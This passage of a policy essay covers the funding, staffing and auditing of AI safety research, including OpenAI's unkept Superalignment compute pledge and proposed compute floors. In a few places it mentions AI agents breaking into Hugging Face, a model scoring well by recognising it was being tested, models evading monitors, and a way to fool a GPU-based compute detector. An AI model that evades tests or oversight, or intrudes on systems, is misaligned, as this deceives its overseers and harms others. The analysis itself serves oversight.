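If every approach needs at least 60% of the budget to achieve anything, an even split wastes all the money. This is a good reason for a small team to specialise, and Google DeepMind's researchers also recommend choosing problems that suit a team's skills. The field can still diversify if different teams specialise in different approaches.

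A small donor should look at how the field's total spending is divided, not diversify its own grants. Suppose other funders put 80% of the field's money into one approach and 20% into another, and both are equally likely to be the one that works. An extra dollar then does more than three times as much good in the less-funded approach, so the donor should give everything to it.

### Ranking by scale, neglectedness and tractability

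Many philanthropic funders compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how few resources it gets and how easily people can make progress on it. These three factors can be multiplied to give the good done by an extra dollar:

(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose solving 1% of problem A does 10 units of good, solving 1% of problem B does 4, and 1% more resources would solve 0.2% of A or 0.1% of B. If A gets $100 million a year and B gets $10 million, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase for A and a 10% increase for B. The extra million would do 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2 units of good in A and 4 × 0.1 × 10 = 4 in B, so B is the better choice even though it is less important and harder to solve.

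People rarely have real numbers for these factors, so they usually give each line of work a score out of ten. This makes it easy to count the same thing twice. For example, someone might give interpretability a low score for neglectedness because hundreds of people work on it, and a low score for tractability because those people have already done the easy projects. The formula avoids this by defining tractability as the effect of a given percentage increase in resources, but scores based on general impressions don't.

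People can also double-count scale by judging each area separately. Suppose alignment, testing and control could each remove half of whatever risk the others leave. Their separate effects add up to 150% of the risk, but together they would remove 87.5%, and whichever came last would remove only 12.5 percentage points.

A funder who scores lines of research one at a time could make the opposite error and reject two lines that depend on each other. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the alignment test and the interpretability method were useful only together, because the test alone gave a misleading 0% and the method measured nothing without a test to apply it to. Funders should therefore also score packages, such as a new test together with the access and interpretability tools needed to trust its results.

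Even a good ranking becomes outdated as research and funding shift. Resistance to attacks was the largest safety subfield at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. By another count, papers on learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became standard practice. In the example above, if other funders raised spending on B from $10 million to $40 million, an extra $1 million would do 1 unit of good instead of 4, and A would become the better choice. A funder should therefore date its scores and record the spending figures behind them, so that it can tell when an area is no longer neglected.

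## Building capacity for safety research outside the companies

A frontier company's safety researchers know its models best, but the company decides what they study and what they may publish. Outsiders can investigate the company's failures without reporting to the people responsible for them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations. One of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood would therefore not have lost its main income by reporting an unwelcome finding.

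Outside researchers usually publish their results, so every company and regulator can use them. They can also work on problems that no customer would pay to solve, such as how to stop people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards after downloading it.

### What outsiders lack

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. It proposes that the companies do that work while outsiders explore new ideas. This division would be a sensible use of scarce chips, but it would leave the companies to check their own strongest models.

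Some safety research is impossible outside an AI company. For example, making a commercial model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions requires the company's own systems, according to a report by MATS, a non-profit that trains safety researchers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the report in late 2025.

Outside organisations also pay less than frontier companies. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, recently received the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises salaries well above those at non-profits and universities, but says it still won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

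### Research grants

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of outside safety research. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. It has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, about four times as much per year as Redwood received from 2021 to 2023.

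Governments work on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 per project. Recipients can also get compute and advice from the institute's researchers. The first grants came in February 2026, which is too recent to judge their results. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), promised a second round, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, and universities can't easily create permanent posts with money that may come only once.

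The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could eventually give far more than either. It gave away only about $41 million in 2025, according to The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in mid-2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. These grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, so only part of the money will pay for safety research.

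These totals don't show what the research achieved. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is a rare attempt to measure results. Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets for making small grants. In 2023 they gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been a stake in a start-up, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its regrantors have given away in total. But this calculation depends on how much money the group later attracted, whatever its research found, and Manifund chose the example with hindsight.

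### Compute and access to models

The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the news site DIGIT. Split equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each. The full £5 million is about 2% of the $350 million that Anthropic seems to have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026, according to the rough estimate given earlier.

Companies also donate compute directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested project is to test whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems more than its skill at attacking them. Credits can't pay a salary, though, and researchers can use them only on the donor's service.

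Outside researchers can pay to send questions to a released model, but however much funding they have, they need the company's permission to test an unreleased one.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives participants a stipend, technical support and access to the company's models, according to Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*. But a company that runs its own programme could turn away its harshest critics. It would be better if companies provided the models and someone else chose the researchers. The Alignment Project comes closer to this, because a government institute runs it and it can offer credits for using companies' models.

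### Shared tools, prizes and conferences

Funding a tool or dataset can be a bargain because many groups can use it. Manifund gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, in 2023. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's interpretability software. Another grant, of $190,000, paid for the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,600 questions that test models for hazardous knowledge. It became the standard test for research on making models forget such knowledge. Manifund listed these grants because they succeeded, so the average grant for a tool probably achieves much less.

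Prizes pay only for success, so researchers have to cover the cost of failed attempts themselves. This makes prizes much less useful to a student who needs a salary. They suit problems where judges can easily check an answer, as in Anthropic's programme that rewards people for finding ways around its safeguards.

Conference tracks for safety research cost even less, and they help mainly because academics need accepted papers to get jobs and promotions. An extra track would probably make less difference now than in 2019, when the main machine learning conferences accepted hardly any safety papers.

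### Training researchers

MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute (MATS, 2026). For 120 fellows, that comes to about $3.6 million, before housing, travel and staff. Coefficient Giving could pay for this many times over, so a lack of money does not limit the number of places.

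MATS reports that its 446 fellows over four years have co-authored more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. But many of them might have done so anyway, and successful alumni are more likely to answer surveys. MATS warns of this bias in a 2025 survey with 123 respondents.

MATS's selection process could provide much better evidence of what the programme adds. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. Mentors ranked 189 of them as candidates they might take. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Those who were never admitted from the waiting list are probably only slightly weaker than those who got in, so MATS could get this evidence by comparing the two groups' careers in a few years.

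### How fast the field can absorb money

The people MATS interviewed said that senior researchers are scarce even when there is money to pay them, and that each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising beginners. Meanwhile, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026.

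Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of supervisors may not be the only problem. The organisers may think the other applicants are not good enough, or may doubt that anyone would hire them afterwards.

Employers told MATS that a fellowship of about three months is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Of roughly 650 alumni of nine programmes, 11% went on to do another programme. Learning to supervise others takes longer. Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in 2023. He now leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on model transparency, so even a very successful researcher took up to three years to reach a senior post.

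The need for supervisors limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose it has 100 supervisors with two trainees each, training takes four years, and half the trainees become supervisors. Fifty people would finish each year and 25 of them could supervise, so the field would grow by 25% a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026.

Hiring from elsewhere would be faster. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which widens the choice of candidates. Higher salaries could also attract senior people from the companies. Hiring them from capability teams would increase safety research and reduce capabilities research, but hiring them from safety teams may only move existing safety work out of the companies.

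The rapid growth since 2024 has changed how funders work. Coefficient Giving has made most of its largest grants for reducing catastrophic risks in 2026, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation. It argues that organisations need time to expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Hurried funders may, however, miss problems and favour people they already know.

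Making part of a grant conditional is one good precaution. Resolution will get $52 million of its $160 million only if it hires successfully and needs the compute.

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff. The shortage may be worse at the OpenAI Foundation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 with two full-time staff, or $125 million per person, compared with about $14 million per person at Coefficient Giving. Manifund would rather recruit more part-time regrantors, because the first $100,000 someone grants may do more good than the last $100,000 from a professional.

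Funders also disagree about whether there is enough to fund. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, while Manifund complains of a lack of good opportunities. A shortage of people who can lead projects could explain both views. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an older post by someone who had just founded one, argues that existing organisations grow too slowly to employ all the available talent. Coefficient Giving now has a programme to find and fund founders.

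AI may change which people the field needs. MATS's interviewees expect less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Some of today's fellows may therefore be training for jobs that will soon disappear, unless they learn to choose research questions and check an AI system's work. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with alignment theory, which would let it fund research without having to recruit as many people.

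Training programmes can also help capability research by accident. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities, two of whom described their work as pretraining at Anthropic. A rough count across nine programmes found about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, at frontier companies but outside their safety teams. That is a modest loss if the other fellows do useful safety work. The 4.5% doesn't include alumni who joined companies' safety teams, though outside organisations lose them too.

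### Money from the companies being studied

Researchers who depend on a company's money have reason to avoid upsetting it, even if nobody asks them to change a result. They may choose topics that won't harm the company, or leave a damaging finding out of the summary. The company can also decide which projects to renew.

Money that comes indirectly from AI companies can cause a similar problem. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan warns that this would make outside scrutiny depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case, since nearly all of its $167 billion is in OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. If its grantees found a danger serious enough to halt OpenAI's sales, the foundation would lose much of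 the money that funds them.

Funders other than the AI companies can, for now, afford safety research on the necessary scale, although the usual argument for relying on the companies is that nobody else can. The bulletin's funding estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, although some money may be counted twice, and only 14% of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, a large share, but one that a government could replace. The argument for relying on the companies is stronger for access to unreleased models, which only they can give, and it may become stronger for funding too if outside researchers need much more compute.

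Refusing all company money would therefore have drawbacks, and good terms can reduce the risk of accepting it. OpenAI has pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and child safety whose members keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms protect individual results from company influence, but they don't protect the choice of topic or decisions about future grants.

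Pooling money from several donors weakens each one's influence, though less so if they are all in the same industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have supported such a fund since 2023, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its total at just over $10 million. For an investigation of a particular company, the safest arrangement is for that company to provide access and someone else to pay the investigators.

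### Choosing between grants, compute and training

Suppose a funder has $3 million. Each research project needs a researcher for a year at $150,000, $100,000 of compute and a quarter of a supervisor's time. Training an experienced researcher to supervise costs $300,000 and takes two years. The table shows how many extra projects the field could run if one of these inputs is scarce and the other two are plentiful.

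| Scarcest input | All $3 million on research grants | All on compute | All on training supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries for researchers | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Supervisors | 0 | 0 | 40 a year, after two years |

In practice, fixing one shortage soon causes another. Suppose a funder has $3 million for projects that lack money for salaries, and there is spare compute for only eight of them. The first eight cost $150,000 each, and the rest cost $250,000 each because the funder has to buy their compute too. The $3 million then supports 15 projects instead of 20.

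Training looks best in the table, but it is also the riskiest choice. If a third of the new supervisors leave for frontier companies, the rest can run about 27 projects a year instead of 40. If the spare researchers and compute are gone two years later, running all 40 will require $10 million a year in new funding.

The interviews suggest that many technical organisations are now most short of supervisors, but a university group with four GPUs may need compute more. A funder can ask each applicant how it would spend another $300,000. If a team would hire two more juniors but has nobody free to supervise them, the funder should offer to pay for a research manager instead.

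## Holding a company to a promised share

Outside funders can pay for independent research, but only a company can decide how to use its own chips. If a company promises some of its chips to safety research, outsiders need a way to check whether it kept the promise. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in 2023, and people still disagree about what it covered.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

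In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike had just announced that they were leaving, and the company moved the remaining members, about 25, to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it had never received anything close to 20%.

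OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior executives routinely refused the team. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

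Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. In both accounts, the team had to bargain for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised it.

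Kahn's sources were anonymous, and none of them gave a figure for what the team received. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. The sources had good reason to hide their names. A clause in OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it, so the people most likely to know about a broken promise could lose a lot of money by reporting it. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and would change it.

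In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower goal than safety in general. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people is safety work, but it does little to control a system more intelligent than its designers. The broader reading also doesn't explain why the team at the centre of the announcement couldn't get more chips.

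In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, a small group it had set up in 2024. That case did not involve a promised share of compute, but it is a reason to attach a pledge to a kind of work rather than to a team, since a company can dissolve a team whenever it likes.

### How much is 20%?

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody gave the Superalignment team a clear method for calculating its 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. Outsiders could also easily miss the words "secured to date" and think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its future compute.

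These differences matter because AI companies' compute grows quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and its total tripled each year after.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | 20% of each year's total | 20% of the first year's total, every year | 20% of the first year's total, spread over four years |
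|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 | 5 |
| All four years | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of all compute | | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |

The most generous reading gives safety ten times as much compute as the middle reading and 40 times as much as the narrowest. If compute quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending does, the most generous reading would give safety 85 times as much as the narrowest.

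A fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share of the total the longer a company waits to deliver it. In the fourth year, 20 units are only 0.7% of the total. A company that spent 6% of its research compute on safety, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, would probably spend several times that. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, and it could keep its promise in the narrowest sense while giving safety research far less priority than "20%" suggested.

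### Writing a pledge that someone can check

OpenAI left at least six things unclear or missing. The table gives one way to settle each, using a hypothetical 10% pledge.

| Term | What OpenAI left open | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Whether the amount would grow with the company | 10% of all the compute the company uses, including rented chips |
| Period | How to spread the compute over four years | At least 10% in every quarter |
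| Eligible work | Aligning superintelligence, or safety in general | Written criteria and a list of projects, with mixed work listed separately and not counted |
| Who decides | Executives could refuse the team's requests | The head of safety research assigns the reserved compute without asking for further approval |
| Who verifies | No outside auditor | An auditor who can see the company's records and publishes the result |
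| Breach | No stated consequence | The company makes up the shortfall in the next quarter and pays a penalty |

A company that falls short of its promised share should have to make up the shortfall as a percentage of its compute, not as a fixed amount. If it owes safety research 10 units out of 100 and delivers them a year later, when it has 300, it gives up only 3.3% of its compute instead of 10%. If it owes ten percentage points, it has to deliver 30 units, so it no longer gains by missing the target.

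A quarterly target could tempt a company to run pointless experiments in the last week of the quarter. It would be better to let the company give spare compute to outside safety researchers, many of whom have very little.

The penalty also has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. For a company that spends about $10 billion a quarter on compute, as Anthropic does, moving 5% of it from safety to capabilities would shift about $500 million a quarter. Suppose this compute is worth $100 million more to the company in capabilities research, and an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing the move. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million.

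California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but caps fines at $1 million per violation. Dean and Larsen would first put compute disclosures in that framework, then move them somewhere with real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect this to encourage internal checks too, because a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure has good reason to make sure it is right.

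### Floors and compulsory publication

A government could also impose the share by law. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested requiring each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research.

The 70% floor on compute that serves customers is mainly a way to slow frontier AI development while letting companies keep earning money. Anthropic, for example, would have to more than double the share of its compute that serves customers, which was below a third in the first half of 2026. To stop companies from using customers as a source of training data, the AI Futures Project would also have them agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others. A government that only wanted more safety research could adopt the second floor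 without the first.

The safety floor would start near 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it to about 25% once the research seemed to be advancing safety without advancing capabilities much. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a floor of 5% to 20% now, partly to work out the details of publication.

The publication rule is the most original part of the proposal. A regulator who enforces an ordinary safety floor has to decide which projects are really safety research, though the company knows far more about them. Under the publication rule, an auditor mostly has to check that the company published the results and code of everything it ran on the reserved compute.

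An example with made-up numbers shows why requiring publication should discourage cheating. A company must use $10 million of compute to meet the safety floor. A genuine safety project would be worth $2 million to it, while a capability project disguised as safety research would be worth $12 million if the results stayed secret. Without a publication rule, the company would choose the disguised project. If it has to publish, its rivals can copy the results and it loses most of its lead. If that reduces the disguised project's value to $1 million, the company will do the safety project instead.

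In this example, the company would still gain by cheating if it kept more than a sixth of the secret value after publication. It would probably lose nearly all the value of a general training method that any rival could adopt the next week. It might keep much more if the method only suited its own model or needed more chips than its rivals had. A company that could wait a year before publishing would also keep most of its lead, so the rule needs a publication deadline.

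The exceptions to publication are another weak point. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask an auditor for permission to withhold more. Findings about architecture are what a company would most like to keep secret, so the auditors would see the full records and be told to make sure any progress on capabilities is published. Because they would still have to recognise such progress, the publication rule reduces but doesn't remove the need to tell safety research from capabilities research.

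Publication may also lead companies to keep their newest code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. Researchers would then test safety techniques on older or simpler systems, and nobody could be sure the techniques worked on the models that matter most. Allowing more secrecy makes the research more relevant but the minimum safety share harder to enforce, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how much secrecy to allow.

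Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. If a team finds a reliable way around a model's biological weapons safeguards, publishing it before the company fixes the problem would help attackers. A published test may end up in the training data of later models, which could learn to recognise it. If a safety project improves capabilities, publishing it spreads the improvement to every competitor, including those in countries without a floor.

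The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative without compulsory publication. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability findings in its own models. The government would adjust the floor to allow for that gain. This would protect secrets better, but it would require auditors to make difficult judgements that the publication rule mostly avoids.

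### What an audit can show

Dean and Larsen describe a database in which a company would have to record who ran each research job, the type of chip, the chip-hours used, and the code and data. For customer work, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the company later trained on any of that text. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

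*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to check both that the recorded compute went where the company says it did and that the company has no unrecorded compute. A company might report 1,000 units, with 100 for safety, and claim a share of 10%. If it also rents 250 units that the auditor doesn't know about, the true share is 8%, even though every entry in its records is correct.

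Some checks don't rely on the company's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it trained models, ran them or sat idle. A detector fitted only to recordings of permitted work, meaning idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and permitted inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

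This is impressive, but a data centre would be harder to monitor. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. Kimpson also found that an operator who secretly ran training during the initial recording could teach the detector to accept training, so an inspector would have to supervise that recording.

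Training and inference can be told apart because the chip does physically different things in each case, but safety and capability research differ mainly in purpose. A company might train the same model on examples of honest answers one day and on examples of better code the next. The two jobs could draw almost the same current, and only someone who looked at the data and understood the project could tell them apart.

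The distinction between training and inference doesn't match the one between research and serving customers. Companies run models internally to write code and generate training data, which is inference but also capability research. Safety researchers often need to train models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on methods that confirm chips are running permitted models. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. A safety floor needs some training to continue because a ban on all training would also stop much safety research.

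Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw the line between safety and capabilities in a way that companies can't easily exploit. They admit that no definition can perfectly predict which work will improve capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they mostly ignore work that uses little compute. This makes sense for a limit on capability research, but under a safety floor the same rule would give a company no credit for useful safety projects that also improve capabilities a little, some of which might be its best.

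Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Taking a new sample every two weeks would soon raise the chance of including one, provided readers could recognise a disguised project from its description.

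Dean and Larsen think an audit with extra safeguards could keep its error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If this means six percentage points of total compute, the audit could give a good idea of whether a company was close to a 70% customer floor. But a company that reported a 5% safety share might be doing no safety research. Publishing safety research is therefore especially useful while the safety floor is low, because outsiders can at least see the work.

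Anthropic makes auditing harder by managing all its compute as a single pool. This lets the company quickly give a safety team more chips or take them away. Because no chips are reserved for safety, an auditor has to check what each job is for. A company could instead set aside a cluster for safety research, which would be much easier to audit. But that cluster might be too small for some experiments and sit idle between others.

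Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let in the outside evaluators it has promised even if its rivals don't. These evaluators could show whether Anthropic's estimate of its safety share is accurate, but they couldn't report a breach because Anthropic has not promised any particular share.

### The White House Accord

The main US agreement on frontier AI safety, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't set a share either. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", though federal legislation could follow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the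 controls include protections against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to other systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates are firmer than those OpenAI gave in 2023, and the promises are easier to check because whether a company has an auditor is a yes-or-no question.

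*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the companies could keep all of these promises while spending almost nothing on safety research. A company could form a safety team, as OpenAI did in 2023, and then refuse its requests for chips. An auditor who reviewed only the company's controls might never notice the refusals.

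The accord could still be a first step towards a share that can be checked. The auditors will already be dealing with the companies, and the standards due in January could require the companies to report how much compute the safety team asked for, how much it got and who refused the rest. Those reports would reveal problems like the Superalignment team's, and the government would not have to choose a percentage.

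### Fixed shares or rules on outcomes

A safety share measures effort, but the public cares about results. A company could meet a legal minimum by spending 25% of its compute on badly chosen experiments, while a rival that made its models safer with 10% would break the law. The minimum also gives a company no reason to choose its best projects, or to do more once it has reached the required share.

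The alternative is to regulate outcomes, for example by requiring a company to show that its models are safe enough before it continues. The company could then meet the standard in whatever way worked best, including with methods that use little compute. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk-based system better in principle than fixed shares. But it warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor applies to every company in the same way and is harder to dispute because it is a number.

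Outcome rules also depend on good tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its perfect alignment score partly because it recognised that it was being tested. If a company's permission to continue depended on such tests, it would have a strong reason to train its models to pass them and less reason to study why the models passed. The AI Futures Project adds that rules about current risk may not encourage research that takes years to become useful.

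As a compromise, IFP, a US think tank, proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research most likely to create severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would avoid slowing companies down before there was a clear reason to, but safety research might start too late if it waited for the threshold. Gan's finding that committing early to a constant share usually has little downside is a reason not to wait.

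Companies can abandon promises about outcomes too. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West describes Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as originally a pledge to stop building more capable systems if the company could no longer control them and ensure their safety. Anthropic loosened the pledge in February 2026. Unlike OpenAI's promise, which was too vague to enforce, Anthropic's was weak because the company could rewrite it when it became hard to keep, and a more precise measurement would not have fixed that.

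A law could set a modest floor for long-term research, such as alignment theory and ambitious interpretability, because nobody can yet judge that work by its results. It could use outcome rules for problems that a company can test for directly, such as whether its safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Floors should be lower for companies with few risky models, since a developer of small translation systems has little reason to spend a quarter of its compute on safety.

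## Checking whether safety work is keeping up, and what to do if it is not

A company can devote a larger share of its effort to safety every year and still fall further behind, because the amount of safety work it needs depends on how quickly its models become more capable.

Suppose each new generation of models brings ten new safety problems. In the first year, the company releases one generation, spends 5% of its research budget on safety and solves eight problems. AI then doubles the pace of capability research each year, and the company responds by doubling safety's share of the budget. With the square-root returns used earlier, each doubling lets it solve only about 41% more problems.

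| Year | Safety share | New generations | New problems | Problems solved | Unsolved at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 20% | 4 | 40 | 16 | 35 |

The safety share quadruples, yet the number of unsolved problems rises from two to 35. If AI doubled the pace of safety research each year too, the company would clear the backlog in the second year. Whether safety work keeps up therefore depends largely on whether AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps everyone else.

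### Signs of a widening gap

Nobody can directly measure the gap between capabilities and safety, so a company or regulator has to look for signs of it. The simplest sign is how fast capabilities are growing. Faster growth leaves less time to solve each safety problem before the next model arrives, though it doesn't prove that safety is falling behind.

A company could also list the serious failures it knows about and can't yet fix, then update the list for each generation of models. It would have to record how bad each failure is, since one agent that hides its actions is a worse problem than ten chatbots that flatter their users. It would also have to search equally hard for failures each time. Otherwise a bigger testing team could make the list longer even if the models were no worse.

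Overestimating safety progress is more dangerous than underestimating it. If models learn to recognise tests or evade monitors, the list of known problems gets shorter while the number of actual problems grows. Weaker tests are therefore a warning sign, and a company should distrust a sudden improvement in its safety results until it knows the cause.

Incidents are the most concrete sign of whether safety work is keeping up, but their number depends on how much people use AI. If incidents triple while use grows fivefold, the rate per task has fallen by 40%, although the public faces three times as many incidents. A company should report both the number and the rate. It should also say when it improves its monitoring, because better monitoring finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed.

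The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that capability progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It added that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

### Has capability growth sped up?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and looked at benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

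METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

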